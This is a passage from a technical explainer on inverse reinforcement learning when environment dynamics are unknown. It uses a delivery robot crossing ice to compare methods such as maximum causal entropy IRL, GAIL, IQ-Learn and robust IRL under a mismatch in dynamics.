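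Herman and colleagues tested the method on a grid laid over a satellite image, where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing forest or open ground. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise carried the agent to one side. In the forest, it succeeded with probability only 0.3, so the agent had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but more reliable routes. The reward was higher at the goal and on lighter parts of the image, such as roads. All forest squares shared the same dynamics, and so did all open squares, which left 45 transition parameters to estimate along with the reward.

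The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy IRL with a transition model estimated from counts to predict the agent's behaviour well, and its own transition model was closer to the true one. When Herman and colleagues applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image, where the agent needed actions it had rarely or never demonstrated, the joint method again predicted behaviour best.

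The test favoured the method in two ways. The demonstrations came from a simulated expert that was soft-optimal by construction, and Herman and colleagues assumed that this expert knew the true dynamics. A real operator may be wrong about the ice. If the operator thinks the robot slips half the time and it really slips one time in five, the estimate from the two forks will still be 0.5. That value is right for inferring the reward, because the operator acted on it, but wrong for planning a route. The general method allows the operator's beliefs to differ from the true dynamics, but the experiment did not test this.

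The method also depends on different situations sharing some structure. The second fork helps only because the detour cost is the same at both forks, just as the satellite experiment relied on all forest squares behaving alike.

### Learning from a log of mixed quality

Records of other trips can fill gaps in the expert's demonstrations. A company may have logs of thousands of trips by novice operators or earlier versions of the robot's software, with many slips among them. Offline IRL learns from such a log and the expert's demonstrations without collecting new data. Even bad driving is useful in the log, because a given command has the same effect on ice whether a novice or an expert issues it.

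Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, first fit a world model to the log and then infer a reward inside it. A world model is unreliable in places that the log barely covers, and a planner tends to find and exploit its mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that some unexplored short cut is safe, the planner will take it. The learner will then lower the reward of the short cut to explain why the expert never did. To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues add a penalty U(s, a) that is larger where the model is less certain. The procedure is as follows:

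1. Fit a world model to all the recorded transitions, and compute U from it.
2. Improve the policy slightly inside the world model, using the present reward plus the penalty as the objective, with a bonus for randomness as in the soft-optimal expert.
3. Generate a trip with this policy inside the world model, compare it with one of the expert's trips, and adjust the reward to reduce the difference, as in maximum-entropy IRL.
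4. Return to step 2.

A nested method learns the policy in an inner loop and the reward in an outer loop. The learner takes one small step in each loop in turn, so it doesn't have to solve a complete planning problem for every candidate reward.

Zeng and colleagues show that the world model needs to be accurate only for the states and actions that the expert visits. Their procedure maximises an approximation to the probability of the expert's actions, and they prove that the approximation's error is at most a constant times the model's average error over those states and actions. The number of transitions required grows with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits multiplied by the number of states the expert visits. If the expert keeps to a tenth of the states, about a hundredth as many transitions are needed.

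This is compatible with the point that learners need to know about actions the expert rejects, because a soft-optimal expert takes every action in a state at least occasionally. The state-action pairs the expert visits therefore include the icy path, and the theorem requires a minimum number of samples of each such pair, however rare. The saving comes from states the expert never reaches. The guarantee is also for predicting the expert's behaviour, which many different rewards can do equally well.

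The penalty also changes the learned reward. If the learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty u from the value of the icy path, the equation for the detour cost becomes c = 10p + u − 2.197. With p = 0.5 and a penalty of 1, c rises from 2.803 to 3.803. The learner attributes some of the operator's caution to a penalty that the operator never felt, so it needs a higher detour cost to explain the trips over the ice. More data would not necessarily remove the error. In one version that Zeng and colleagues describe, U depends on how widely the model expects outcomes to vary, and outcomes on ice vary however accurately the learner estimates their probabilities.

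Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies learning to move: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They used 5,000 expert demonstrations and three kinds of log. A "medium" log comes from a partly trained policy, a "medium-replay" log comes from that policy's training history, and a "medium-expert" log also includes expert behaviour. The table gives the true reward earned as a share of the expert's. Behaviour cloning used only the expert demonstrations, so it has one result for each body.

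| | Medium log | Medium-replay log | Medium-expert log | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70% | 87% | 95% | 80% |
| Half-cheetah | 63% | 76% | 92% | 37% |
| Walker | 74% | 74% | 78% | 43% |

As the theory predicts, the method did best with the medium-expert log, which covers the expert's behaviour most completely. It did worst relative to its rivals on the hopper with the medium log, where behaviour cloning and two other methods all beat it. Zeng and colleagues call the gaps small where their method lost, but in this case the best rival scored 25 per cent more. They also used the reward learned with the medium-expert log to train a policy with the medium-replay log. This policy did about as well as one from IRL on the medium-replay log directly, which suggests that the reward was not tied to one log, although the dynamics were the same in both.

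Later work has questioned both the penalty and the world model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) examines uncertainty penalties in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. The penalties helped on some tasks with narrow data, but each task needed a different penalty strength, and in a set of maze tasks they consistently made results worse. Tuning the penalty is harder in IRL because the learner has no true reward to check whether a setting helped.

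*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) drops the world model, which Park argues makes Zeng and colleagues' method more complex, less stable and harder to scale. His method estimates the value of each action directly from the log, lowers the values of actions that are rare in the log, and then fits the reward to those values. Park reports better results than behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods, but he does not list Zeng and colleagues' method among the baselines. The gaps in the log also remain. Park's method assigns a low value to an untried action whether or not the action is bad, whereas a world model would make an uncertain prediction about it.

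### How many samples a simulator has to supply

A simulator removes the coverage problem, but the learner still has to estimate the transition probabilities from repeated draws. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) worked out how many draws are enough.

Their learner tries to recover the whole set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. The estimate has error ε if every reward in the true set lies within ε of some reward in the estimated set, at every state and action, and the other way round. Rewards range from −1 to 1. The learner knows the expert's policy and samples every action in every state equally often until the estimate is accurate enough. If the dynamics are the same at every step, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total number of draws is at most

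(8H²SA / ε²) × [log(SA / δ) + (S − 1)C],

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and H the horizon, meaning the number of steps in a trip. C is a factor that grows only logarithmically with the other quantities.

- **States and actions.** The learner has to sample each of the SA pairs separately. Each pair also has S possible next states, which means S − 1 unknown probabilities. The total therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of states, but only in proportion to the number of actions.
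- **Horizon.** A mistake about the next state affects the rewards of all the remaining steps, up to H of them. The probabilities must be H times as accurate to compensate, and this takes H² times as many draws. If the dynamics are different at each step, the learner has H separate models to estimate and the factor becomes H³.
- **Error.** Halving ε takes four times as many draws, as with any average of random samples.
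- **Confidence.** δ appears only inside logarithms, so near-certainty costs little extra.

For a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, trips of ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8 × 100 × 25 × 4 / 0.01, or 8 million. C is about 28, which makes the bracket about 690. The bound is therefore around 5.5 billion draws, or 55 million for each move in each square. A simulator producing 100,000 transitions a second would finish in about 15 hours. A physical robot making one move a second would take about 175 years, even if somebody could place it in the right square each time.

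The figure is so large because the worst-case guarantee has to hold for every reward in the set and for dynamics in which a move could lead to any of the 25 squares. In a real grid, a move reaches only a few neighbouring squares, and a learner given this information would need far fewer draws. But Metelli and colleagues show that, for the hardest problems, no method can improve on the growth rates by more than logarithmic factors.

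Many IRL methods assume that the reward depends only on the state, which can make the problem harder. Suppose one path leads to yard A with probability 0.501 and otherwise to yard B, while another path leads to each with probability 0.5. An expert who picks the first path must like A at least as much as B. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.499, it will draw the opposite conclusion, even though the error is tiny. If the reward can also depend on the action, this error no longer forces the opposite conclusion, because a slight preference for the first path itself would explain the choice. Metelli and colleagues add that state-only rewards may still be learnable, though not by estimating the transition model and recovering every reward that fits it.

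## Learning a reward without writing down a model

Estimating the dynamics can take more data than anyone has, yet reinforcement learning often works without them. In Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of every action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α is a small step size.

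The update uses the next state but not its probability. If the robot slips on a fifth of its crossings, about a fifth of the updates for the icy path will come from slips, so the estimate will settle near the right average. Rawat and Rust note that convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state.

An IRL learner can't use this update directly, because demonstrations don't include r. If it ran Q-learning in the inner loop of a nested method, it would need a new round of trials for every candidate reward. Several methods avoid that repetition, but each needs some other source of information about the environment.

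### Reweighting sampled trips

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected one set of trips and reused it for every candidate reward. Their learner starts from a baseline policy, such as picking actions at random, which produces each trip τ with probability B(τ). It then looks for new probabilities P(τ) that minimise

Σ P(τ) log (P(τ) / B(τ)), where the sum runs over all possible trips,

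while keeping the average features under P close to the expert's. The sum is the relative entropy, which measures how far P departs from the baseline. In the solution, P(τ) is proportional to B(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)), where f(τ) lists the feature totals for the trip and θ lists the reward weights that the learner wants to find.

B(τ) still contains the transition probabilities, but the learner doesn't need to know them. Suppose it samples trips by following some other policy in the same environment. The probability of a trip under either policy is the probability of its actions times the probability of its transitions. The transition part is the same for both, so it cancels when the learner divides one by the other. Each sampled trip therefore gets the weight

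(probability of its actions under the baseline / probability of its actions under the sampling policy) × exp(θ · f(τ)).

The learner adjusts θ until the weighted average of the features matches the expert's.

For example, suppose the simplified robot problem has a slip probability p of 0.5 and a true detour cost c of 2.803. The robot makes 200 practice trips, choosing the long path with probability 0.8. It takes the long path 160 times and slips on 20 of its 40 crossings. If the baseline chooses each path with probability 0.5, each long trip gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each crossing gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Before the learner applies the reward, the weighted counts are therefore 100 long trips, 50 safe crossings and 50 slips. The learner never estimates p, which affects the result only through the number of slips in the sample.

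The answer is still wrong, because sampling removes the need for a transition table but does not remove the bias towards lucky outcomes. If the learner knows that the ditch carries a penalty of 10, the factor exp(−10) reduces the weight of the slips almost to zero. The predicted share of long trips is then 100 exp(−c) / (100 exp(−c) + 50), which equals 90 per cent when c is −1.50. The 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL gave the same answer for the same reason.

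This bias did not prevent good results in Boularias and colleagues' tests. In one test, an agent moved around a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where 30 per cent of moves failed. With ten demonstrations and only ten random practice trips, their method learned a reward similar to the true one. A maximum-entropy method that first estimated a transition table did not learn that the goal was valuable. The grid has 10,000 combinations of square and move, and ten trips of 100 steps supply only 1,000 transitions, so most of the table had no data. Reweighting needs only feature averages over whole trips, which can be estimated from far fewer samples.

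On a simulated racetrack, the two methods did about equally well. The model-based method was given the possible outcomes of each move and had to estimate only the chance of success. A third method, which trained a new policy by trial and error for each candidate reward, did worse because it needed so many samples.

Boularias and colleagues also tried ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The policy they learned from ten human demonstrations caught the ball every time after 1,000 sampled trips. They considered the toy's dynamics too hard to model accurately, but still filtered the human recordings to fit a simulator. Their reward learning was model-free, but on the grid and the racetrack they used the true transition probabilities to turn each learned reward into a policy.

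Reweighting works badly when the practice trips rarely resemble the expert's. If the robot chose the long path once in 1,000 trips, a sample of 100 trips would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no long trips at all. Any that did appear would count 500 times. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore improved the sampling policy as they went. They learned a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, by minimising

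average cost of the demonstrations + log of the average of exp(−cost(τ)) / q(τ) over the sampled trips,

where q(τ) is the probability of a trip under the policies that produced the sample. The first term favours a low cost for the demonstrations. The second prevents the learner from giving everything a low cost. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new trips to the sample.
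2. Adjust the cost, which is a neural network, using the demonstrations and all the trips so far.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost, and return to step 1.

As the policy improves, the trips become more like the demonstrations and the weights become less extreme. Finn and colleagues used the method on a real robot, which learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack. They did not have to supply a model, but step 3 fits one. It approximates the dynamics near the latest trips with linear equations and uses them to plan. The method therefore handles unknown dynamics, as they claim, but it is not strictly model-free.

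### Training a classifier to recognise the expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), asked why a learner that only wants to imitate the expert should find a reward first. They studied what happens when a learner runs IRL and then finds the best policy for the resulting reward. Their answer uses the occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times that an agent expects to take each action in each state:

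ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), where the sum runs over all time steps t.

An agent's expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ is the agent's occupancy measure. Two agents with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward under any reward function. Ho and Ermon proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and that the match is exact if the learner places no restriction on the reward.

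An exact match is undesirable when there are only a few demonstrations, because the learner would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do. GAIL uses a softer comparison. It trains a classifier D to estimate the probability that a given state and action came from the expert, while the learner's policy π tries to make the two indistinguishable:

minimise over π, maximise over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

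E is an average over the expert's or the learner's behaviour, and H(π) is the entropy of the learner's choices. In each round, the learner collects trips, the classifier trains on them, and the learner shifts its policy towards actions with a high D.

Suppose the robot starts by choosing each path half the time. For each path, the best classifier outputs the operator's share divided by the sum of the operator's and the robot's shares. That is 0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64 for the long path and 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17 for the short one, so the robot shifts towards the long path. If it ignores the entropy bonus, it stops shifting when it takes the long path 90 per cent of the time, where D is 0.5 for both paths. The robot now behaves like the operator, but the classifier no longer favours either path. GAIL therefore produces a policy but no lasting reward. A later variant, adversarial IRL, tries to fix this by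 giving the classifier more structure.

Ho and Ermon report that GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks. GAIL doesn't use transition probabilities, but the learner has to run its own policy in the environment throughout training, because E_learner changes whenever the policy does.

### Fitting values to recorded transitions

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, object that relative entropy IRL indirectly uses knowledge of the environment, because it samples trajectories from it. They wanted a method that needs only the demonstrations.

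Their first algorithm assumes that both the reward and the value of each action are weighted sums of known features. If the expert takes action a in state s and then a′ in s′, the reward should be about Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′). Combining this relation across all recorded steps gives a fixed matrix that converts any reward weights into value weights. The learner computes this matrix once, then searches for the reward weights that make the expert's actions most probable under the soft-optimal formula, without ever solving a planning problem.

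Their second algorithm drops the matrix and fits the value weights directly to the expert's choices. It doesn't use next states, so it amounts to behaviour cloning, with a standard classifier predicting the expert's action from the features.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis tested both algorithms on blackjack, a grid and noughts and crosses, with between 10 and 10,000 demonstrations. In blackjack, the first algorithm outperformed every method it was compared with, even though those methods were given the dynamics. Extra information can always be ignored, so this result must reflect weaknesses in those methods. One of them, maximum-entropy IRL, did not improve with more demonstrations. In noughts and crosses, the features of a move described the board after that move, so they already encoded the rules and the learner lacked only a model of the opponent.

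*IQ-Learn* (2021) carries the idea beyond weighted sums. A soft-optimal agent's values determine its policy, and together with the transitions they also determine its reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over all next states.

The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, so the learner can search over Q alone instead of using an outer loop for the reward and an inner loop for the policy. To recover the reward, it can replace the sum over possible next states with an average over the observed ones.

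For the robot, the operator's choices give Q(long) − Q(short) = 2.197. Suppose three of the ten recorded crossings end in the ditch. The states after a crossing then have an average value 3 below the depot's, so r(long) − r(short) = 2.197 − 3 = −0.803, and the estimated detour cost is 0.803. A learner that estimated p as 0.3 by counting slips and used the equation c = 10p − 2.197 would get the same number. The true cost is 2.803, and both learners get it wrong because they rely on the same ten crossings. Leaving out the transition table saves computation and avoids assumptions about the form of the dynamics, but it doesn't add any information about how often the robot slips on the ice.

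Avoiding those assumptions can be an advantage. Rawat and Rust describe an estimator of this kind by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025), who compared it with methods that estimate the dynamics explicitly. An explicit model gives more precise results if the researcher knows the form of the dynamics. As the model becomes more flexible, the results become less precise, and eventually the model-free estimator does better. For the icy path, the model is a single number, so there is little to gain by avoiding it. A 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang looks at a case at the other extreme, people reading serialised fiction. Readers decide whether to continue partly based on what they expect from the next episode, and nobody knows how to write down the probability of each possible next episode.

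Recorded data also limits what these methods can learn about rarely chosen actions. According to Rawat and Rust, Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain showed in 2025 that GAIL and IQ-Learn leave Q undetermined outside the states and actions the expert visits. Their method, GLADIUS, trains a second neural network to predict the average value of the next state, so that an unlucky transition isn't counted as an error in Q. The user must also know the reward of one action in every state to obtain a unique reward. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) presents what it describes as the first provably sample-efficient IRL algorithm for recorded data.

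Rawat and Rust point out that model-free methods also assume the expert's expectations match the recorded transitions. A method with an explicit model can at least represent an operator who overestimates the danger of the ice, but model-free methods don't represent the operator's beliefs separately.

### The reward that needs no environment at all

Setting v to zero in the general formula for rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy leaves

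r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s),

which requires no transition probabilities, simulator, trials or even recorded next states. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator.

After a thaw or any other change in the dynamics, this reward is no more useful to the robot than a copy of the operator's policy, because a soft-optimal agent with this reward follows π in every environment. Suppose that every state has value zero. The value of an action is then just its immediate reward, λ log π(a | s), whatever the transition probabilities are. The value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ) = λ log Σ π(a | s), which is λ log 1, or zero, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This matches the value we assumed, and for γ below 1 it is the only solution. The agent's policy is proportional to exp(log π(a | s)), which equals π(a | s).

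The table shows how often a soft-optimal robot takes the long path when the ice changes after training. The operator took that path on 90 per cent of trips when p was 0.5.

| Slip probability p | With the true reward (c = 2.803) | With the log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 30.9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 90% |

An agent that strictly maximises the log-policy reward, without the soft-optimal randomness, can behave even more oddly. The logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so any action the operator was not certain to take earns a negative reward. The agent will therefore favour routes on which the operator's choices were predictable.

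This reward can arise unintentionally. If relative entropy IRL infers both the ditch penalty and the detour cost, and matches the operator's averages exactly, it returns a ditch penalty of 0 and a detour cost of −2.197. The two paths' rewards then differ by log 0.9 − log 0.1, as in the log-policy reward. Half of the operator's crossings ended in the ditch, and so did half of the practice crossings, so the method finds no evidence that the operator wanted to avoid it.

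### How much access each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Source of information about the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | Transition probabilities | The known value of p |
| Relative entropy IRL | Simulator or live trials | Slips in one set of practice trips |
| Guided cost learning | Simulator or live trials | Slips in repeated practice trips, and local models fitted to them |
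| GAIL | Simulator or live trials | Slips in repeated practice trips |
| Tossou and Dimitrakakis' first algorithm, *IQ-Learn*, GLADIUS | Recorded data only | Slips in the recorded trips |
| Log-policy reward | Recorded choices only | None |

"No model needed" is therefore true in the sense that most of these methods never store the number p. But every method in the table except the last needs p or evidence about it, often a lot of it. Current IRL methods can require thousands of practice runs, according to *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026). If the delivery robot made 1,000 trips, choosing its path at random, it would cross the ice about 500 times and end up in the ditch about 250 times. A simulator would avoid the damage, but somebody would have to build p into it first.

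A learner can use the expert's recorded trials instead of running new ones. Relative entropy IRL can also use old trips by anyone else, provided that the learner has the probability of that person choosing each action and the trips cover the relevant choices.

### Reducing the number of trials

Much of the learner's effort goes into exploration, because it has to discover good behaviour for each new reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, observe that this turns the easier problem of imitation into repeatedly solving the harder problem of reinforcement learning. The demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so the learner can avoid searching the whole environment. They prove that using the demonstrations this way can make learning exponentially faster, and report a significant speed-up on continuous control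 tasks.

Starting a robot at states from the demonstrations can exponentially reduce the number of attempts it needs. Suppose a route has ten forks with two branches each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the depot. A robot that turns at random will succeed once in 1,024 trips on average. If it can start at demonstrated states, it can practise the last fork first, then the one before it, and so on. Trying both branches at each fork takes 20 attempts. The robot must be able to start in the middle of the route, which is easy in a simulator but may require someone to carry a real robot there. It still has to make the attempts, because the demonstrated states don't show what happens on the other branches.

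Another approach is to learn a model during the trials and use it to learn more from each one. Han and colleagues' method, MPAIL2, learns from camera images of a task, without a record of the expert's actions. As the robot practises, it trains a world model that predicts how a compressed version of the image will change after each action. The robot uses this model to compare possible plans under the current reward, executes the best ones and learns from the results. The method then updates the reward to distinguish the robot's experience from the demonstrations, much as GAIL's classifier does.

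Han and colleagues tested the method on real robot arms, with three training runs for each task. They also tested it without the planner, and then without either the planner or the world model. The table gives the success rates. Only behaviour cloning had access to the expert's actions.

| | MPAIL2 | Without the planner | Without planner or world model | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 64% | 0% | 94% |
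| Picking up and placing an object | 82% | 16% | 0% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 4% | 0% | 34% |

The robot learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes of training. Han and colleagues reported results for the best saved version of each policy, which they chose after testing. The final versions of MPAIL2 scored 62, 68 and 35 per cent, and the one for block pushing did worse than behaviour cloning. An operator had to reset the objects between attempts. The model-free version never completed a task within the same training limit, though it might have succeeded with more practice.

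The world model was useful for more than one reward. A robot that had learned to push a block in one direction reached 90 per cent success in the opposite direction after about 20 minutes, while training from scratch reached 88 per cent after 50 minutes. The two tasks had the same physics but different goals. Han and colleagues cite earlier work, including SAILOR, a method from a 2025 paper that Swamy co-wrote, as evidence that planning makes a learner more robust. Learning a model may therefore be the fastest approach when none is supplied.

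### Language models and known dynamics

Text generation is one important application in which the learner has a perfect model of the environment without having to estimate it from data. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. Every such transition has probability 1, even when it leads to a text that nobody has ever written.

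The general reward formula then needs no estimated probabilities. With no discounting, adding up the rewards of all the tokens in a reply gives

λ log π(reply | prompt) + v(prompt) − v(finished reply),

because the values of the partial texts in between cancel. No reward follows the end of the reply, so v(finished reply) is zero, and v(prompt) is the same for every reply to that prompt. If a soft-optimal writer with λ = 1 produces reply A nine times as often as reply B, the total reward of A must be 2.197 higher. The robot's operator had the same odds, but the learner also had to account for 10p. Here it has nothing to add, although it still can't tell how the reward divides among the individual tokens. The copied policy is also safer than the robot's, because adding a token to a text will have the same effect next year.

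Tool use changes this. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists agents that perform deep analysis among recent uses of language models. When an agent runs a search or a program, the next state contains output that the agent did not write, and in a conversation it contains the user's reply. The probabilities of these outcomes are unknown, and they can change when somebody updates a website or a program. If an expert avoids a command, the learner again has to work out whether the expert dislikes the command or expects it to fail.

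Live trials can also take up most of the training time. *EnvRL* (2026) trains language-model agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, with extra objectives that reward them for learning their environment's dynamics. On average, interacting with the environment took 154.6 seconds, while updating the policy took 14.3 seconds. An IRL method that retrained such an agent for every candidate reward would have to repeat those interactions each time.

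## What a wrong model does to the learned reward

A learner that does more than copy the expert's policy needs information about how the environment responds, and that information can be wrong. The learner may have estimated the chance of slipping from too few crossings, or trained in a simulator whose ice has too much grip. In 2016, Herman and colleagues knew of no study of how well IRL copes with a wrong transition model. Later results seem to conflict. One proves a limit on how much reward the learner can lose through a small model error, while another shows that even a tiny error can lead it to infer a completely different reward function.

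### Real, believed and assumed dynamics

The robot example involves three slip probabilities, which can all differ. The real one determined how often the robot slid while the operator controlled it. The operator chose paths based on the slip probability they believed was correct. The learner interprets those choices using the slip probability it assumes.

For a soft-optimal operator with λ = 1, the log odds of taking the long path are 10 times the believed slip probability, minus c. The learner solves the same equation with its own slip probability, so

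inferred c = true c + 10 × (assumed p − believed p).

The real slip probability affects the learned reward only indirectly. Operators form their beliefs by watching what happens, and learners often estimate p by counting slips.

Suppose the true cost is 2.803, the operator rightly believes that p is 0.5, and the learner wrongly assumes that there is no ice. The learner infers c = −2.197, as if the operator liked the long path. The operator's choices at this fork don't contradict that. A robot that plans with the same wrong model will also take the long path on 90 per cent of trips, as the operator does, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the model.

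The mistake becomes visible when the model changes and the reward stays the same. The table gives the share of trips on which a soft-optimal robot takes the long path when it keeps the inferred reward but plans with the correct slip probability.

| Slip probability the learner assumed | Inferred cost c | On the ice (p = 0.5) | After a thaw (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.197 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.2 | −0.197 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
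| 0.5 (correct) | 2.803 | 90% | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.803 | 30.9% | 0.3% |

After a thaw, the learner that assumed no ice now has the right model, but its robot still takes the long path on 90 per cent of trips. With the true reward, it would do so on 5.7 per cent. Each needless detour lowers the true reward by 2.803, so the robot loses about 2.4 per trip on average.

The bottom row shows that correcting a model can make behaviour worse. A learner that overestimated the danger expected the operator to avoid the ice more often than they did, and explained the extra crossings by inferring that the operator disliked the detour more than they did. When someone corrects the slip probability to 0.5, the robot starts crossing the ice on 69 per cent of trips and ends up in the ditch on about 35 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the operator. Anyone who improves the environment model therefore needs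 to infer the reward again.

### How much reward a mismatch can cost

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that trains and acts in one environment but receives demonstrations from another. For example, a self-driving car might learn from an expert who drove a car with different technical characteristics. The learner knows its own dynamics but not the expert's, and interprets the demonstrations as if the two were the same.

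The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. The reward depends only on the state, because the best action for reaching a goal may differ between the two environments. Viano and colleagues compare this learner with an ideal one, whose expert demonstrates in the learner's own environment. They judge both by the true reward in that environment, and prove that the difference in value is at most

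γ Rmax / (1 − γ)² × d, where Rmax is the largest size of the reward in any state.

The mismatch d measures how much the transition probabilities differ between the two environments. Each state and action has a total, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states, and d is the largest of these totals. If the icy path has a slip probability of 0.5 in one environment and 0.55 in the other, the chances of reaching the ditch and the depot each differ by 0.05, so d is 0.1.

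If the learner visits every state as often as the expert did, it earns exactly what the expert earned in the other environment, so its loss is the difference between the best achievable values in the two environments. The bound comes from limiting this difference. A different next state can be worth up to Rmax / (1 − γ) more or less, the largest total reward available from any state. The effect of the mismatch on a single step is therefore at most γd times this amount. It can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted steps multiplies the bound by another 1 / (1 − γ).

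With Rmax = 1, d = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 9. Total reward can range from −10 to 10, so the largest possible loss is 20, and the bound rules out more than half of the possible range of losses. At γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 990, but the largest possible loss is 200, so the bound is uninformative. In general, the bound is useful only if d is below 2(1 − γ) / γ, which is about 0.22 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. A d of 0.02 corresponds to an error of one percentage point in the slip probability.

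Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator has to be. If γ is 0.99, guaranteeing that the learner loses no more than 1 per cent of the conceivable range requires knowing the slip probability to within about 0.0001. If the slip probability is near 0.5, estimating it that closely by counting slips would take over 90 million crossings for 95 per cent confidence. That accuracy is enough for the guarantee, but a learner may do well with much less.

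They also give an example in which a loss does occur. An agent makes one choice and then stays forever in either a good state, with reward 1 per step, or a bad state, with reward −1. In the learner's environment, one action always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one. In the expert's environment, the first action leads to the bad state with probability ε, so the expert ends up there a fraction ε of the time even though it always picks that action. The learner must match how often the expert ends up in each state, but its own actions never fail, so it has to choose the bad state on purpose a fraction ε of the time.

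For this example, d is 2ε and the loss is γd / (1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the learner loses 0.9 out of a possible 9. Viano and colleagues cite this example to support their claim that their bound is tight. It does show that a loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the loss contains only one factor of 1 / (1 − γ), while the bound has two. At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, the loss is 9.9, a hundredth of what the bound allows. The example therefore gives no evidence that losses can rise with γ as steeply as the bound does.

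A learner may also be unable to match the expert at all. Suppose the operator's robot passes the halfway point of the long path on 90 per cent of trips and lands in the ditch on 5 per cent. If the learner's robot slips on only a fifth of its crossings, it will land in the ditch on 2 per cent of trips when it takes the long path equally often, so no policy can reproduce both figures. Viano and colleagues give an exact test of whether a match exists, using the learner's transition probabilities and the expert's state visits.

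### Training against an opponent

In the three-state example, the learner mistakes the expert's bad luck for a choice. Viano and colleagues' robust algorithm offers another explanation for the bad outcomes. During training, an imaginary opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst move available. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate how often the agent visits each state in the learner's environment when the opponent sometimes takes over.
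2. Lower the reward of states that the agent visits more often than the expert did, and raise the reward of states it visits less often.
3. Update the learner's policy to do as well as possible against the opponent, and the opponent's policy to do as much damage as possible.
4. Return to step 1 until the visits match, then keep the learner's policy and discard the opponent.

In the three-state example with ε = 0.05, setting α to 0.95 removes the loss. The opponent sends the agent to the bad state 5 per cent of the time, which accounts for all the expert's accidents, so the learner's own policy always chooses the good state. The right setting is α = 1 − d/2, so choosing it requires knowing d, the size of the mismatch. In general, the robust algorithm's guarantee is weaker than the standard one, because its bound has an extra term of 2Rmax(1 − α) / (1 − γ)².

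The opponent is also limited to moves that are possible in the learner's environment. If the operator drove on ice and the learner's robot trains after a thaw, neither path leads to the ditch, so the opponent cannot reproduce the operator's slips, however often it takes over.

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm on four grid worlds and on a fifth grid whose reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. They added noise by sending the agent to a random square on 0 to 20 per cent of the expert's moves and 0 to 10 per cent of the learner's. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL did worse as the difference between the expert's noise and the learner's grew. The robust version stayed much closer to a policy planned with the true reward. A model-free variant, based on relative entropy IRL, also beat its standard counterpart on a continuous grid.

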